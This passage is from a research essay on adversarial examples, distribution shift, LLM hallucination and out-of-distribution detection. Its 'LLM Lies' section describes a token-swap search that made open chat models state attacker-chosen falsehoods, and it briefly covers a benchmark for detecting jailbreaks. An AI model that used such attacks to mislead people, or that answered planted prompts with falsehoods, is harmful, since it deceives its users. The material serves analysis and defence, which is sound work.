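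A developer may share the blame for a failure that an attacker caused deliberately. If a detector fails whenever an image is blurred, it will also fail on images blurred by accident, and the developer could have discovered this with an ordinary test. A developer is harder to blame for missing a weakness that only a long search could reveal, unless the system protects something that people have an obvious motive to attack.

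The distinction also affects which remedies work. Goodfellow points out that if the attacker moves first, the defender can train the model on those attacks and will usually win. But if the defender moves first, the attacker can study the finished model and adapt, which makes defence extremely difficult. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies that defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and thirteen other defences.

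An accident is more like an attack in which the attacker moves first, because its cause doesn't adapt to the defense. Fog doesn't change when a developer retrains a model on foggy pictures. In experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, training on blank images, which a failed upload might produce, nearly eliminated mirages on them. But developers have to anticipate the accident, and training on one kind of unusual input may do little for another, as the results on wrong images from the same domain showed.

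Remedies for random disturbances may not stop an attacker at all. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network trained in the ordinary way on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Training with random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial changes hardly changed the error rate, which was 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Adversarial training, which keeps creating new attacks on the network as it learns and adds them to the training examples with the right labels, reduced the error rate to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

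### Does training against attacks help with natural changes?

Adversarial training might also help with accidents if it taught a model to rely less on fragile details, but early evidence from photographs was discouraging. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) compared many ImageNet classifiers and found that robustness to artificial changes, including attacks, often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied collections of images was the main approach that helped with natural changes, but it still left much of the gap in accuracy between standard and naturally changed images.

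Vassilev and colleagues report that adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on unaltered data, although Goodfellow and colleagues saw the error rate on digits fall slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the program must keep generating attacks throughout training.

Some newer results are more favourable. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) studied a natural difference between training recordings, which each focused on a particular bird, and test recordings, which came from passive microphones that picked up the whole soundscape. Adversarial training improved classification on the soundscapes. The paper also cites earlier work in which the method helped with changes in the inputs and in the correlations between features and labels.

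*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the mixed results. The researchers studied a classifier with two features. One always indicates the right label, as an animal's shape does in principle, and the other is a misleading cue, like the ground under a cow. They trained one classifier on normal data, altered the data to attack that classifier, and trained a second on the altered data. They then tested the second on data in which the cue no longer went with the label.

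Earlier research found that adversarial training can make a model rely more on misleading cues. Wang and colleagues found that it can instead reduce this reliance if the attack limits the change to each input value separately, as in the example with 10,000 pixels. When the cue was only moderately correlated with the label, adversarial training usually reduced the model's reliance on it. When the correlation was very strong, the training did so only if the genuine feature was easier to distinguish than the cue.

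A rough calculation with cows and camels shows why. Suppose the animal's shape points towards the right label with an average strength of 1, and the ground does so with a strength of 1 when it matches the label and −1 when it doesn't. If the ground matches in 75% of pictures, its average strength is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. An attack that takes 0.2 from each feature reduces shape from 1 to 0.8, a loss of 20%, and ground from 0.5 to 0.3, a loss of 40%. This makes shape more useful relative to ground, so the second classifier relies on it more.

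Now suppose the ground matches in 95% of pictures and is twice as easy to read as the shape. Its average strength is 2 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.8. The same attack reduces this to 1.6, a loss of 11%, while shape still loses 20%. The second classifier therefore relies more on the ground and will do worse on a picture of a cow on a beach.

The theory covers linear classifiers, and its supporting experiments used artificial data made to match its assumptions. On those data, standard adversarial training, which generates new attacks on the model at each step, followed the same pattern as the simplified version. Wang and colleagues did not test the explanation on photographs or sound recordings, where it is much harder to measure how easy each feature is to learn.

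## Whether hallucinations are a kind of adversarial example

Adversarial and accidental inputs differ in intent, but both could trigger the same weakness in a model. Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) go further in *LLM Lies*, arguing that hallucination may be "another view of adversarial examples".

An adversarial example is an input and a hallucination is an output, so a hallucination can't literally be a kind of adversarial example. The claim is more interesting if it means that ordinary hallucinations have the same cause as the ones attackers produce.

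### The argument and the experiment

The argument has three premises:

- Replacing a few tokens in a question can make a model give a false answer that the attacker chose in advance.
- A string of nonsense can produce the same false answer.
- A theorem shows that suitable changes to the input can make an attention block, a basic component of language models, produce any output.

Yao and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a fundamental characteristic of these models, and not just a result of flawed training data or overfitting.

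To test the first two premises, they collected common-sense questions that language models had answered correctly, such as who founded Apple. They wrote a false answer to each by swapping one element, as in "The founder of Apple is Barry Diller". A program then searched for the prompt $\tilde{x}$ that made the false answer $\tilde{y}$ as probable as possible:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\max_{x} \log p(\tilde{y} \mid x)$$

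The program used the model's internal weights to estimate which token swaps would raise this probability most, and listed 256 candidates for each position. It tried 1,024 prompts with one swap each, kept the best and repeated. One version of the attack started from the real question and ran for up to 128 rounds, while the other started from 20 random tokens and ran for up to 1,000. People judged whether the replies matched the chosen falsehoods.

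The targets were two small open models of 2023, so the success rates are of historical interest only:

| Starting point | Vicuna-7B | LLaMA2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Real question | 92.31% | 53.85% |
| Random tokens | 80.77% | 30.77% |

The success rate on LLaMA2 rose from 23.08% with a string of 10 random tokens to 65.38% with 30.

### Twenty-six questions

The paper doesn't state how many questions it used, but all six percentages are multiples of 1/26. The four in the table correspond to 24, 14, 21 and 8 successes out of 26. The published attacks on Vicuna cover about 25 different questions, and one about the Narnia books appears twice, so the test set probably had 26 entries. With so few entries, 8 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 50%, and 24 successes with a rate from about 76% to 98%.

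Some of the successes are also doubtful. The list of altered questions for LLaMA2 has 14 entries, the same as the number of successes. In one, the model's answer is that the new millennium began in 2001, which is strictly correct. In two others, the model gives the false answer and then retracts it. For example, one response names Charles Dickens as the author of *Romeo and Juliet*, then adds that Dickens did not write the play. The search made the false sentence probable but did not prevent a contradiction after it.

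Many of the prompts contain a hint. The altered question about Apple includes "Barry", and the one that led Vicuna to name New York as the US capital includes "NY". Even the supposedly meaningless string that produced "Napoleon Bonaparte was the 16th President" contains the word "Napoleon". A person who had to guess the meaning of the string might mention Napoleon too. Yao and colleagues noticed this pattern and call these tokens "semantically induced".

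Some attacks work differently. Vicuna named Donald Trump as the winner of the 2020 election after the program replaced "who" with "agn" and the question mark with "IF". Neither change suggests Trump, so this is a better example of a small, meaningless alteration that produces a falsehood.

### What the theorem proves

An attention block combines information from different positions in a text. For position $i$, it computes a weighted average:

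$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V e_{x_j}, \qquad \sum_j A_{ij} = 1$$

Here $e_{x_j}$ is the embedding of token $j$, the list of numbers that represents it. $W_V$ is a matrix learned in training, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$.

The proof picks a target token $t$ and adds $e_t - e_{x_j}$ to the embedding at every position $j$. Each embedding then becomes $e_t$, so the output is

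$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V e_t = W_V e_t$$

This is correct, but it only shows that the average of several identical things is the thing itself. If the question is "Who founded Apple?" and the target is "Barry", the altered input has "Barry" at every position and none of the question remains. The theorem sets no limit on the size of the change, so it does not show whether a small one would be enough.

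The proof also covers only one block, while a language model stacks many of them with other computations in between. Yao and colleagues nevertheless state the theorem as if it applied to any response from a language model. The same proof also works for true answers. Replacing every token with "Jobs" yields the output for "Jobs", so the theorem can't show that models have any particular tendency towards falsehood.

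In a related experiment, researchers adjusted the embeddings directly and got Vicuna to produce 99.86% of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. This shows that someone with access to the model's internals can steer it to almost any single token. But the experiment started from random prompts, and a user can only enter real tokens, not arbitrary embeddings.

### From planted falsehoods to ordinary ones

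The conclusion wouldn't follow even if all three premises were true, because they would show only that attacks can cause hallucinations, not that the hallucinations people normally encounter arise in the same way.

Like the evolved images that fooled AlexNet, these prompts came from a search, which can find failures that would rarely happen by accident. Starting from a real question, the program could test up to 128 × 1,024 = 131,072 altered versions. If only one version in 10,000 produced the false answer, even a random search of that size would almost certainly find one.

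The test also used questions the models could answer correctly, but many ordinary hallucinations happen because a model doesn't know the fact, as when DeepSeek-V3 made up dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Making a model immune to token swaps wouldn't teach it the date, and scoring that rewards guessing would still encourage it to give one.

*LLM Lies* measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction for the first token in each reply. Entropy was usually low for unaltered questions and higher for the attacks. A cutoff of 1.6 let through every unaltered question but blocked 46.1% of the nonsense prompts and 61.5% of the altered questions. The comparison leaves out the most relevant group, ordinary questions that the model answers falsely. If their entropy resembled that of the attacks, the claim of a common cause would be more plausible.

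There seems to be no later study that makes this comparison for chatbots, but research on machine translation has come closer.

### One inserted word

*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) showed that translation systems could produce output "completely untethered from the source material". A simple search could find such cases by inserting one extra token into a sentence that the system had translated properly. Many common designs were susceptible. Transformers did better than an older design, but the method could still make them hallucinate about 15% of the time on average.

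The test for a hallucination compares the translations before and after a change to the input. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) scored both translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. It counted a hallucination if the original translation scored at least 20 and the new one no more than 3.

The translation results support a connection much more strongly than the attacks on Vicuna do, because a stray word at the start of a sentence could easily be an accident and doesn't hint at the wrong translation. But searching for a word that triggers a hallucination still inflates the figures. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) drew its inserted tokens from 300 words of high, medium and low frequency, plus punctuation. If each of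 300 words had an independent 1% chance of triggering a hallucination, a search through all of them would find a trigger for 95% of sentences.

Researchers distinguish these cases from natural hallucinations, which occur without any alteration. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) gives misspellings and capitalisation errors as examples of alterations that can trigger hallucinations. The two kinds look similar inside a model. The introspection study triggered hallucinations, measured how much each token contributed to the output, and built a detector from the resulting pattern. The detector found natural hallucinations in human-annotated English–Chinese and German–English translations better than the alternatives the researchers tried. *Towards Opening the Black Box* also found that a model made little use of the source sentence when it hallucinated, much as vision-language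 models can answer from the question without using the image.

However, the causes in training appear to differ. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) found that inserting words into a sentence was most likely to cause a hallucination if the model had memorised that sentence. They traced two kinds of natural hallucination, fluent but unrelated text and endless repetition, to particular patterns of noise in the training data. These findings are compatible with the detector's success, because memorisation and noisy data could both lead a model to generate text without using the source, which is the behaviour the detector identifies.

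In translation, a hallucination that researchers deliberately trigger can closely resemble a natural one but have a different cause. If the same is true of chatbots, attacks could help researchers find the signs of hallucination, but removing the triggers used in those attacks wouldn't necessarily remove natural hallucinations.

### Errors in random noise

For image classifiers, there is a more precise argument that attacks and accidents are connected. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a linear model and an image that it classifies correctly. They add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. If the model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

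$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

$\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the value below which a share $\mu$ of the standard normal distribution lies. When $\mu$ is 1%, this value is −2.33, so with noise of 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away.

This distance doesn't depend on the number of pixel values, $n$, but a typical noisy copy is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ away from the original. A small colour image from the CIFAR-10 dataset has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. A 1% error rate among those copies thus implies an error about 24 times closer to the original.

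Even if the error rate were one in a million, the nearest error would be about 0.48 from the original image, less than one-eleventh of the distance to a typical noisy image. A test with a few thousand noisy images would probably find no errors, although an attacker could find one every time. This may be why Szegedy and colleagues found that noise did so little harm to networks that small, deliberate changes could always fool.

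Real networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula was approximately right for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. One classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted an error of that kind at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. When the researchers plotted a flat slice of image space through the panda and two errors, one from noise and one from the attack, both errors lay in the same connected region. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier view that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets, although other slices looked more complicated.

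They also apply a theorem that holds for any classifier, whatever shape its errors form. If the classifier misclassifies a share $\mu < 1/2$ of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within a distance of $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ from an error. The theorem does not limit how far the original image is from an error.

On this account, attacks are a way of locating ordinary errors. An attack finds the closest error in a large set, and random noise occasionally hits the same set. This is nearly the reverse of the claim in *LLM Lies* that ordinary errors are a kind of attack.

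The argument is convincing for noise, but it doesn't extend to every unusual input. Training against attacks improved robustness to noise in these experiments, but in one test it reduced accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. The geometry also depends on inputs that can vary continuously. Text is made of discrete tokens, so the formula doesn't predict how many token swaps it takes to turn a question into one that a language model answers falsely.

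### Patterns that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers are so sensitive to changes people can't see because those changes alter patterns that really do help to predict the label.

They call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the correct label $y$, which is either 1 or −1:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

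A useful feature is robust if it still correlates positively with the right label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input. Suppose a faint texture points towards the right label with an average strength of 0.3, and an attacker can shift that strength by 0.5 without anyone noticing. The texture is useful on ordinary photographs, but under attack its average strength falls to −0.2, so it points away from the right label. Nothing in ordinary training discourages a model from using such a texture.

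To test this, the researchers altered training images very slightly so that a classifier gave each one a chosen wrong label, then assigned that label to the image. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these seemingly mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The new classifier reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the researchers had chosen the wrong labels at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance. If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the original classifier, the new one should have learned nothing useful about real cats. In a stricter version, the researchers gave every class a fixed wrong label, so that all dogs might be labelled cats. The visible content of the images then consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the new classifier still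 reached 43.7% accuracy.

The stricter version addresses an objection that *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) investigated. When labels are random, the small alterations might add traces of the features that people recognise, and a classifier could learn from those. With fixed labels, learning from these features would lower its score on ordinary photographs.

A second objection shows that the explanation is incomplete. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a search for alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. These alterations fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a new network only 0.8% of the time, whereas a standard attack fooled a new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment, standard attacks led to 23.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs, but his alterations led to only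 2.5%, so they evidently carried no useful information about the chosen label.

Nakkiran also built a task with no subtle patterns to exploit, in which a network had to tell nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones. A tenth of the training labels were wrong. After the network had fitted nearly all of them, a change of 0.01 per pixel could reverse its answer on almost any test image, although a simple classifier could have withstood changes of 0.9.

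In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that some adversarial examples come from such defects. They had meant to claim only that useful patterns are partly responsible, which neither objection refutes. If that is right, fixing the defects can't eliminate the problem.

Researchers still dispute how useful the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested whether they help outside ordinary classification. According to a summary in *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), they perform poorly when a network learns without labels or has to transfer what it learned to another task. They may therefore be closer to misleading cues, such as the grass in a photo of a cow, than to general knowledge of what a cow looks like. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They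 Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that adversarial examples instead result from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere with one another.

The full title of *LLM Lies* echoes Ilyas and colleagues by calling hallucinations "not bugs, but features". Ilyas and colleagues trained new classifiers on attacked images to show that the alterations carried useful information. Yao and colleagues ran no comparable experiment on their prompts, so their claim about hallucinations has much less support than the original claim about adversarial examples.

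### What people see in the same images

If a classifier responds to real patterns, people might be able to recognise some of them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed which label a computer had given to adversarial images. For most of the images, they picked the computer's label at rates well above chance.

The result shows that people can often detect the pattern behind a computer's wrong label, but not that they would make the same mistake. Someone who had to choose between "baseball" and "starfish" for the evolved image with red stitching would probably pick "baseball", as the computer did. But guessing the computer's answer is different from seeing a baseball. The participants also chose from a list, which gave them a hint that the computer didn't have.

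It also doesn't show that people and networks process images in the same way. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reviews many comparisons and describes networks as promising but not yet adequate models of human object recognition. It recommends checking whether people and networks make errors on the same individual images, which is a stricter test than comparing overall accuracy.

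These findings make "hallucination" a poor description of an attacked classifier's error. In clinical terms, the error is closer to an illusion, which is a misreading of something that is really there. The classifier's answer depends heavily on the image, including details that people overlook, and a tiny change to those details changes the answer. A translation system has nearly the opposite problem when its output hardly depends on the source sentence. "Hallucination" describes that error much better, even when a researcher triggered it by deliberately inserting a single word.

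## Detecting unusual inputs and declining to answer

Whatever causes a hallucination, a system can keep it from the user by detecting the problem and declining to answer. Its developers must determine whether the model's answer is likely to be right and whether the input has an answer at all.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) sorts questions into three groups: answerable ones that the model gets right, answerable ones that it gets wrong, as it might with a faint X-ray, and unanswerable ones, such as the question about the capital of Freedonia. Ideally, a model would answer only the first group. The usual approach is to estimate confidence in the answer and decline when it is low, which assumes that a single confidence score can identify both of the other groups.

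### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A detector computes a score $s(x)$ for each input $x$ and flags the input if the score is above a threshold. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more unusual input.

*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) describes how developers usually set the threshold. They pick an acceptable rate of false alarms, such as 1%, score a set of ordinary inputs, and place the threshold so that about 1% of those scores are above it. This method requires no unusual inputs, but it doesn't measure how many unusual inputs the detector will catch.

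To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a random unusual input $x'$ scores as more unusual than a random ordinary input $x$. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a formula equivalent to this one, in which a tie counts as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr[s(x') > s(x)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[s(x') = s(x)]$$

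Suppose three ordinary X-rays score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two photographs of cats score 0.3 and 0.6. The cat scores higher than the X-ray in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots detections against false alarms as the threshold moves. Researchers also use AUROC for the first question, where it measures the chance that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one.

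### Confidence and energy

The simplest score is the softmax confidence subtracted from one:

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_j p_j$$

Softmax confidence is still competitive with more elaborate scores for detecting unusual inputs, according to Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. But it misses any unusual input that the classifier labels confidently, such as a cat photograph labeled as pneumonia with 95% confidence. When Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images, softmax confidence and similar scores let through more than 60% of the unusual ones on average. On pictures of striped textures, the scores did about as well as chance.

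Low softmax confidence also flags ordinary inputs that are ambiguous. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, each with its own label, so the classifier spreads its probability among those labels. Li and colleagues used several scores of this kind to tell such photographs from images of unfamiliar things, and the scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. The energy score, which dates from 2020, keeps it:

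$$s(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{h_j}$$

The pneumonia classifier was 95% confident on both images, with logits of 2 and −1 for the first and −5 and −8 for the second. The first image's energy score is −2.05 and the second's is 4.95, so the second looks much more unusual.

The energy score misses unusual inputs that produce a high logit. Suppose a classifier with a single layer and no offsets gives an X-ray logits of 2 and 0. Multiplying every pixel value by five changes the logits to 10 and 0. The energy score falls from −2.13 to −10, so the unnaturally bright image appears more ordinary than the original. Ordinary training doesn't directly prevent this, because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the loss.

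### Distance from the training examples

Another approach ignores the labels' scores and looks at the features $z$ that enter the final layer. The developer averages the features of the training images for each label $c$ to get a centre $\mu_c$, and estimates how the features vary around the centres, which gives a matrix $\Sigma$. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre is then

$$s(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)^\top$$

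The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to differences in features that vary little across the training images. Suppose that among pictures of cats, one feature typically varies by 1 and another, unrelated feature by 0.1. A difference of 0.5 from the average cat picture adds 0.25 to the score if it is in the first feature and 25 if it is in the second.

This score misses unfamiliar inputs whose features resemble those of a known category. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used it to detect dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because nothing in training had required the network to distinguish cats from dogs.

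Even when the features differ, the distance includes many irrelevant ones. In tests on four ImageNet classifiers, keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the researchers had to use the unusual images to find those combinations, and in one classifier the combinations that worked best for one set of images made detection worse on other sets.

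Raghuram and colleagues use the nearest training examples instead of the centres, and do this in every layer. If a classifier labels a picture "cat" but its nearest neighbours in an earlier layer are mostly dogs, the picture is suspicious. They designed the detector for both accidental and adversarial inputs, and tested it against an attack that targeted the nearest neighbours.

### Disagreement among repeated answers

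A third approach is to run the model several times with some randomness and measure how far the results differ. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, did this with image classifiers by randomly switching off some of the network's units in each run. If run $i$ of $T$ gives the probabilities $p^{(i)}$, and $\bar p$ is their average, the disagreement is

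$$s(x) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} H\bigl(p^{(i)}\bigr)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used above for missing images.

Suppose two runs each give "pneumonia" and "healthy" 50%. The entropy of their average is 0.693, the same as the entropy of each run, so the disagreement, which is the difference between the two, is zero. An ambiguous but ordinary X-ray might produce this result. If one run gives pneumonia 99% and the other gives it 1%, the average is again 50%, but each run has an entropy of only 0.056. The disagreement is now 0.637, which suggests that training did not determine the answer.

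Disagreement between runs does not reveal inputs on which every run is confidently wrong in the same way, and an attacker can exploit this. Attacks usually push the probability of one label towards 100%. This lowers the entropy of the runs' average prediction, and their disagreement can never exceed that entropy.

For a language model, the equivalent is to sample several answers to the same question. Semantic entropy uses a second model to group answers that mean the same thing. In its simplest form, with $q_g$ as the share of answers in group $g$, it is

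$$s(x) = -\sum_g q_g \log q_g$$

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which would have scored 1.10, the maximum for three answers. If a vision-language model says three times that a five-legged dog has four legs, the score is zero. Sampling therefore works best when the model is guessing, and worst when a misleading cue or a false premise leads it to give the same wrong answer every time.

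Comparing samples was very effective in the audit of Apple's model, but Huang and colleagues found it weak for vision-language models. Comparing ten samples per question separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of about 0.62 and took about nine times as long as answering once. Most of their questions were multiple-choice or yes-or-no, so guesses could vary much less than they can on open questions.

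### How many alarms are right

AUROC doesn't depend on how common unusual inputs are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are unusual. Its detector catches 80% of the unusual ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises

$$0.80 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 9{,}900 = 80 + 495 = 575$$

alarms. Only 80 of these, or 14%, are right, and the detector misses 20 unusual inputs.

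This detector is very good by the usual standards, with an AUROC of 0.96 if the scores of ordinary and unusual inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread. If 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs were unusual, 64% of its alarms would be correct. If only 100 were unusual, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% for half of its alarms to be correct.

If the system in the example declines to answer after every alarm, it rejects 495 inputs it could have handled in order to stop 80 it couldn't.

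### Real questions with false premises

Wagner tested whether the scores for the first question also work for the second. The test questions came from CREPE, a collection from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of CREPE's questions rest on a false premise. Wagner gave 500 of these and 500 sound questions to five models from three families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

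| Method of detecting a false premise | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer (trained classifier) | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| The words of the question alone | 0.59 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.69–0.73 |
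| Simpler probe, from the difference between average activations | 0.74–0.78 |

Answer confidence was at or near chance at distinguishing questions with false premises from sound ones. The models answered both kinds of question with similar fluency. Asking the models about the premise directly did moderately better on four of them (0.64 to 0.67) but worse than chance on the fifth, Qwen2.5-3B, which called nearly every question sound.

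The probes worked best, which suggests that the activations contain information about the premise that doesn't appear in the answers. In an earlier test in the same study, the probes scored higher, reaching 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions. But the unanswerable questions there are often philosophical, and a classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87. The CREPE questions all come from one forum, so their wording is a much weaker clue, and the lower CREPE scores are more trustworthy.

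Confidence can help detect some questions that have no answer. When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented countries, the model's confidence distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.90, because it was lower for names that the model recognised as fictional. Its confidence did not drop in this way for the false premises in CREPE.

Telling a model to watch for false premises led it to challenge many sound questions too. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B explicitly challenged none of 120 false premises. When told to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of 120 sound questions. Wagner then used the probe to choose which questions got the extra instruction. With this method, Llama challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions, compared with 26% and 20% when the same number of questions were chosen at random.

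With equal numbers of questions with and without false premises, this raises the share of challenges made to questions that do have one from 56% to 75%. At the natural rate of one false premise in four questions, the share rises from 30% to 50%. Neither increase supports the paper's description of precision roughly tripling. A challenge can also be wrong even when the question does have a false premise. An automatic check confirmed only 53% of the corrections that Llama gave when it received the instruction every time, though the check missed some correct ones that were worded differently.

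Wagner proposes using two thresholds, so that the model answers only if the question seems answerable and the answer seems right. On SelfAware, this let Llama give 75% of its correct answers while meeting set limits on the other two groups, compared with 31% for a single confidence threshold. The test set contained only 16 correct answers, so these percentages represent 12 and 5 answers. A single score trained on both signals did slightly better, with 13. Using both signals therefore seems reasonable, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and larger models may be better at judging premises when asked.

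### Conflict and ignorance

Huang and colleagues also use two scores, but look for two kinds of weakness in the evidence behind an answer. Their method, published in February 2026, treats each feature that enters the output head as evidence for or against each possible output $j$. It adds up the evidence for $j$ to get $e_j^+$ and the evidence against it to get $e_j^-$. The two scores are

$$\text{conflict} = \sum_j \eta_j^+\,\eta_j^-, \qquad \text{ignorance} = \sum_j e^{-e_j^-}$$

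Here $\eta_j^+$ and $\eta_j^-$ are the support for $j$ and the opposition to it, each between 0 and 1 and measured relative to the other outputs. Conflict is high when the same output has both strong support and strong opposition. Ignorance is high when the features rule out few outputs. An output with opposing evidence of 3 adds 0.05 to the ignorance score, while one with opposing evidence of 0.1 adds 0.90. For a whole reply, the method averages each score over its tokens.

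The researchers tested four vision-language models on four kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce harmful material it should refuse. The AUROC here is the chance that a wrong or harmful reply scores higher than an acceptable one within the same kind of test.

| Test | Conflict | Ignorance | Best of five existing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.742 |
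| Jailbreaks | 0.757 | 0.665 | 0.752 |
| Adversarial examples | 0.836 | 0.861 | 0.717 |
| Out-of-distribution images | 0.894 | 0.948 | 0.694 |

On average, conflict was better at detecting hallucinations and ignorance was better at detecting out-of-distribution images, but the results varied a lot between models. On InternVL2.5, ignorance detected hallucinations much better than conflict did (0.768 to 0.611). On out-of-distribution images, nearly all of ignorance's advantage came from DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, and on two of the other models the scores differed by less than 0.005.

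The very high figures for out-of-distribution images also call for some caution. The test used yes-or-no questions, and Qwen2.5-VL got only 27% of them right, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Its errors must have been lopsided. For example, it may have wrongly answered "yes" far more often than it wrongly answered "no". In that case, a score that happened to be higher for "yes" than for "no" would detect most errors without measuring any lack of evidence.

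Each of these figures compares good and bad replies within one kind of test, so none shows whether the four failures look different from one another inside the model. To find out, Huang and colleagues compared the distributions of the scores layer by layer. The four kinds separated fairly clearly in some layers of the decoder, where adversarial examples stood out most, but not in others.

This is some evidence against treating hallucinations and adversarial examples as the same thing. But the hallucination tests used multiple-choice questions, the adversarial and out-of-distribution tests used yes-or-no questions, and the jailbreak tests mixed open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Since the method averages over the words of the reply, question format alone could explain part of the separation. A better test would ask the same question about ordinary, attacked and unfamiliar versions of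 the same picture.

With "None of the above" added to the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-VL chose it 0.27% of the time and InternVL2.5 never did. When the prompt told them to choose it if unsure, Qwen2.5-VL still did so less than 5% of the time and InternVL2.5 less than 1%. Every question had a valid answer among its options, so the models were partly right to choose it rarely. But they got about 27% and 31% of these questions wrong, and even with the instruction they abstained on far fewer.

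### What no detector can learn from ordinary data

There are also mathematical limits on detection. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, consider an algorithm $A$ that receives a set $S$ of $n$ ordinary examples and produces a classifier that can also flag inputs as unusual. Let $D$ be a mixture of ordinary and unusual inputs, $R_D$ the average loss on that mixture, and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of classifiers available. Detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

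$$\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Bigr] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

for every mixture $D$ under consideration. In words, with enough ordinary examples, the algorithm must come close to the best available classifier, whatever the unusual inputs turn out to be.

Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this if $D$ can be any mixture, except in trivial cases. The main obstacle is overlap. Suppose a hospital's new machine produces some X-rays that its old machine could also have produced. Whether a detector should flag those images depends on how many patients the new machine scans, and training examples from the old machine contain no information about that.

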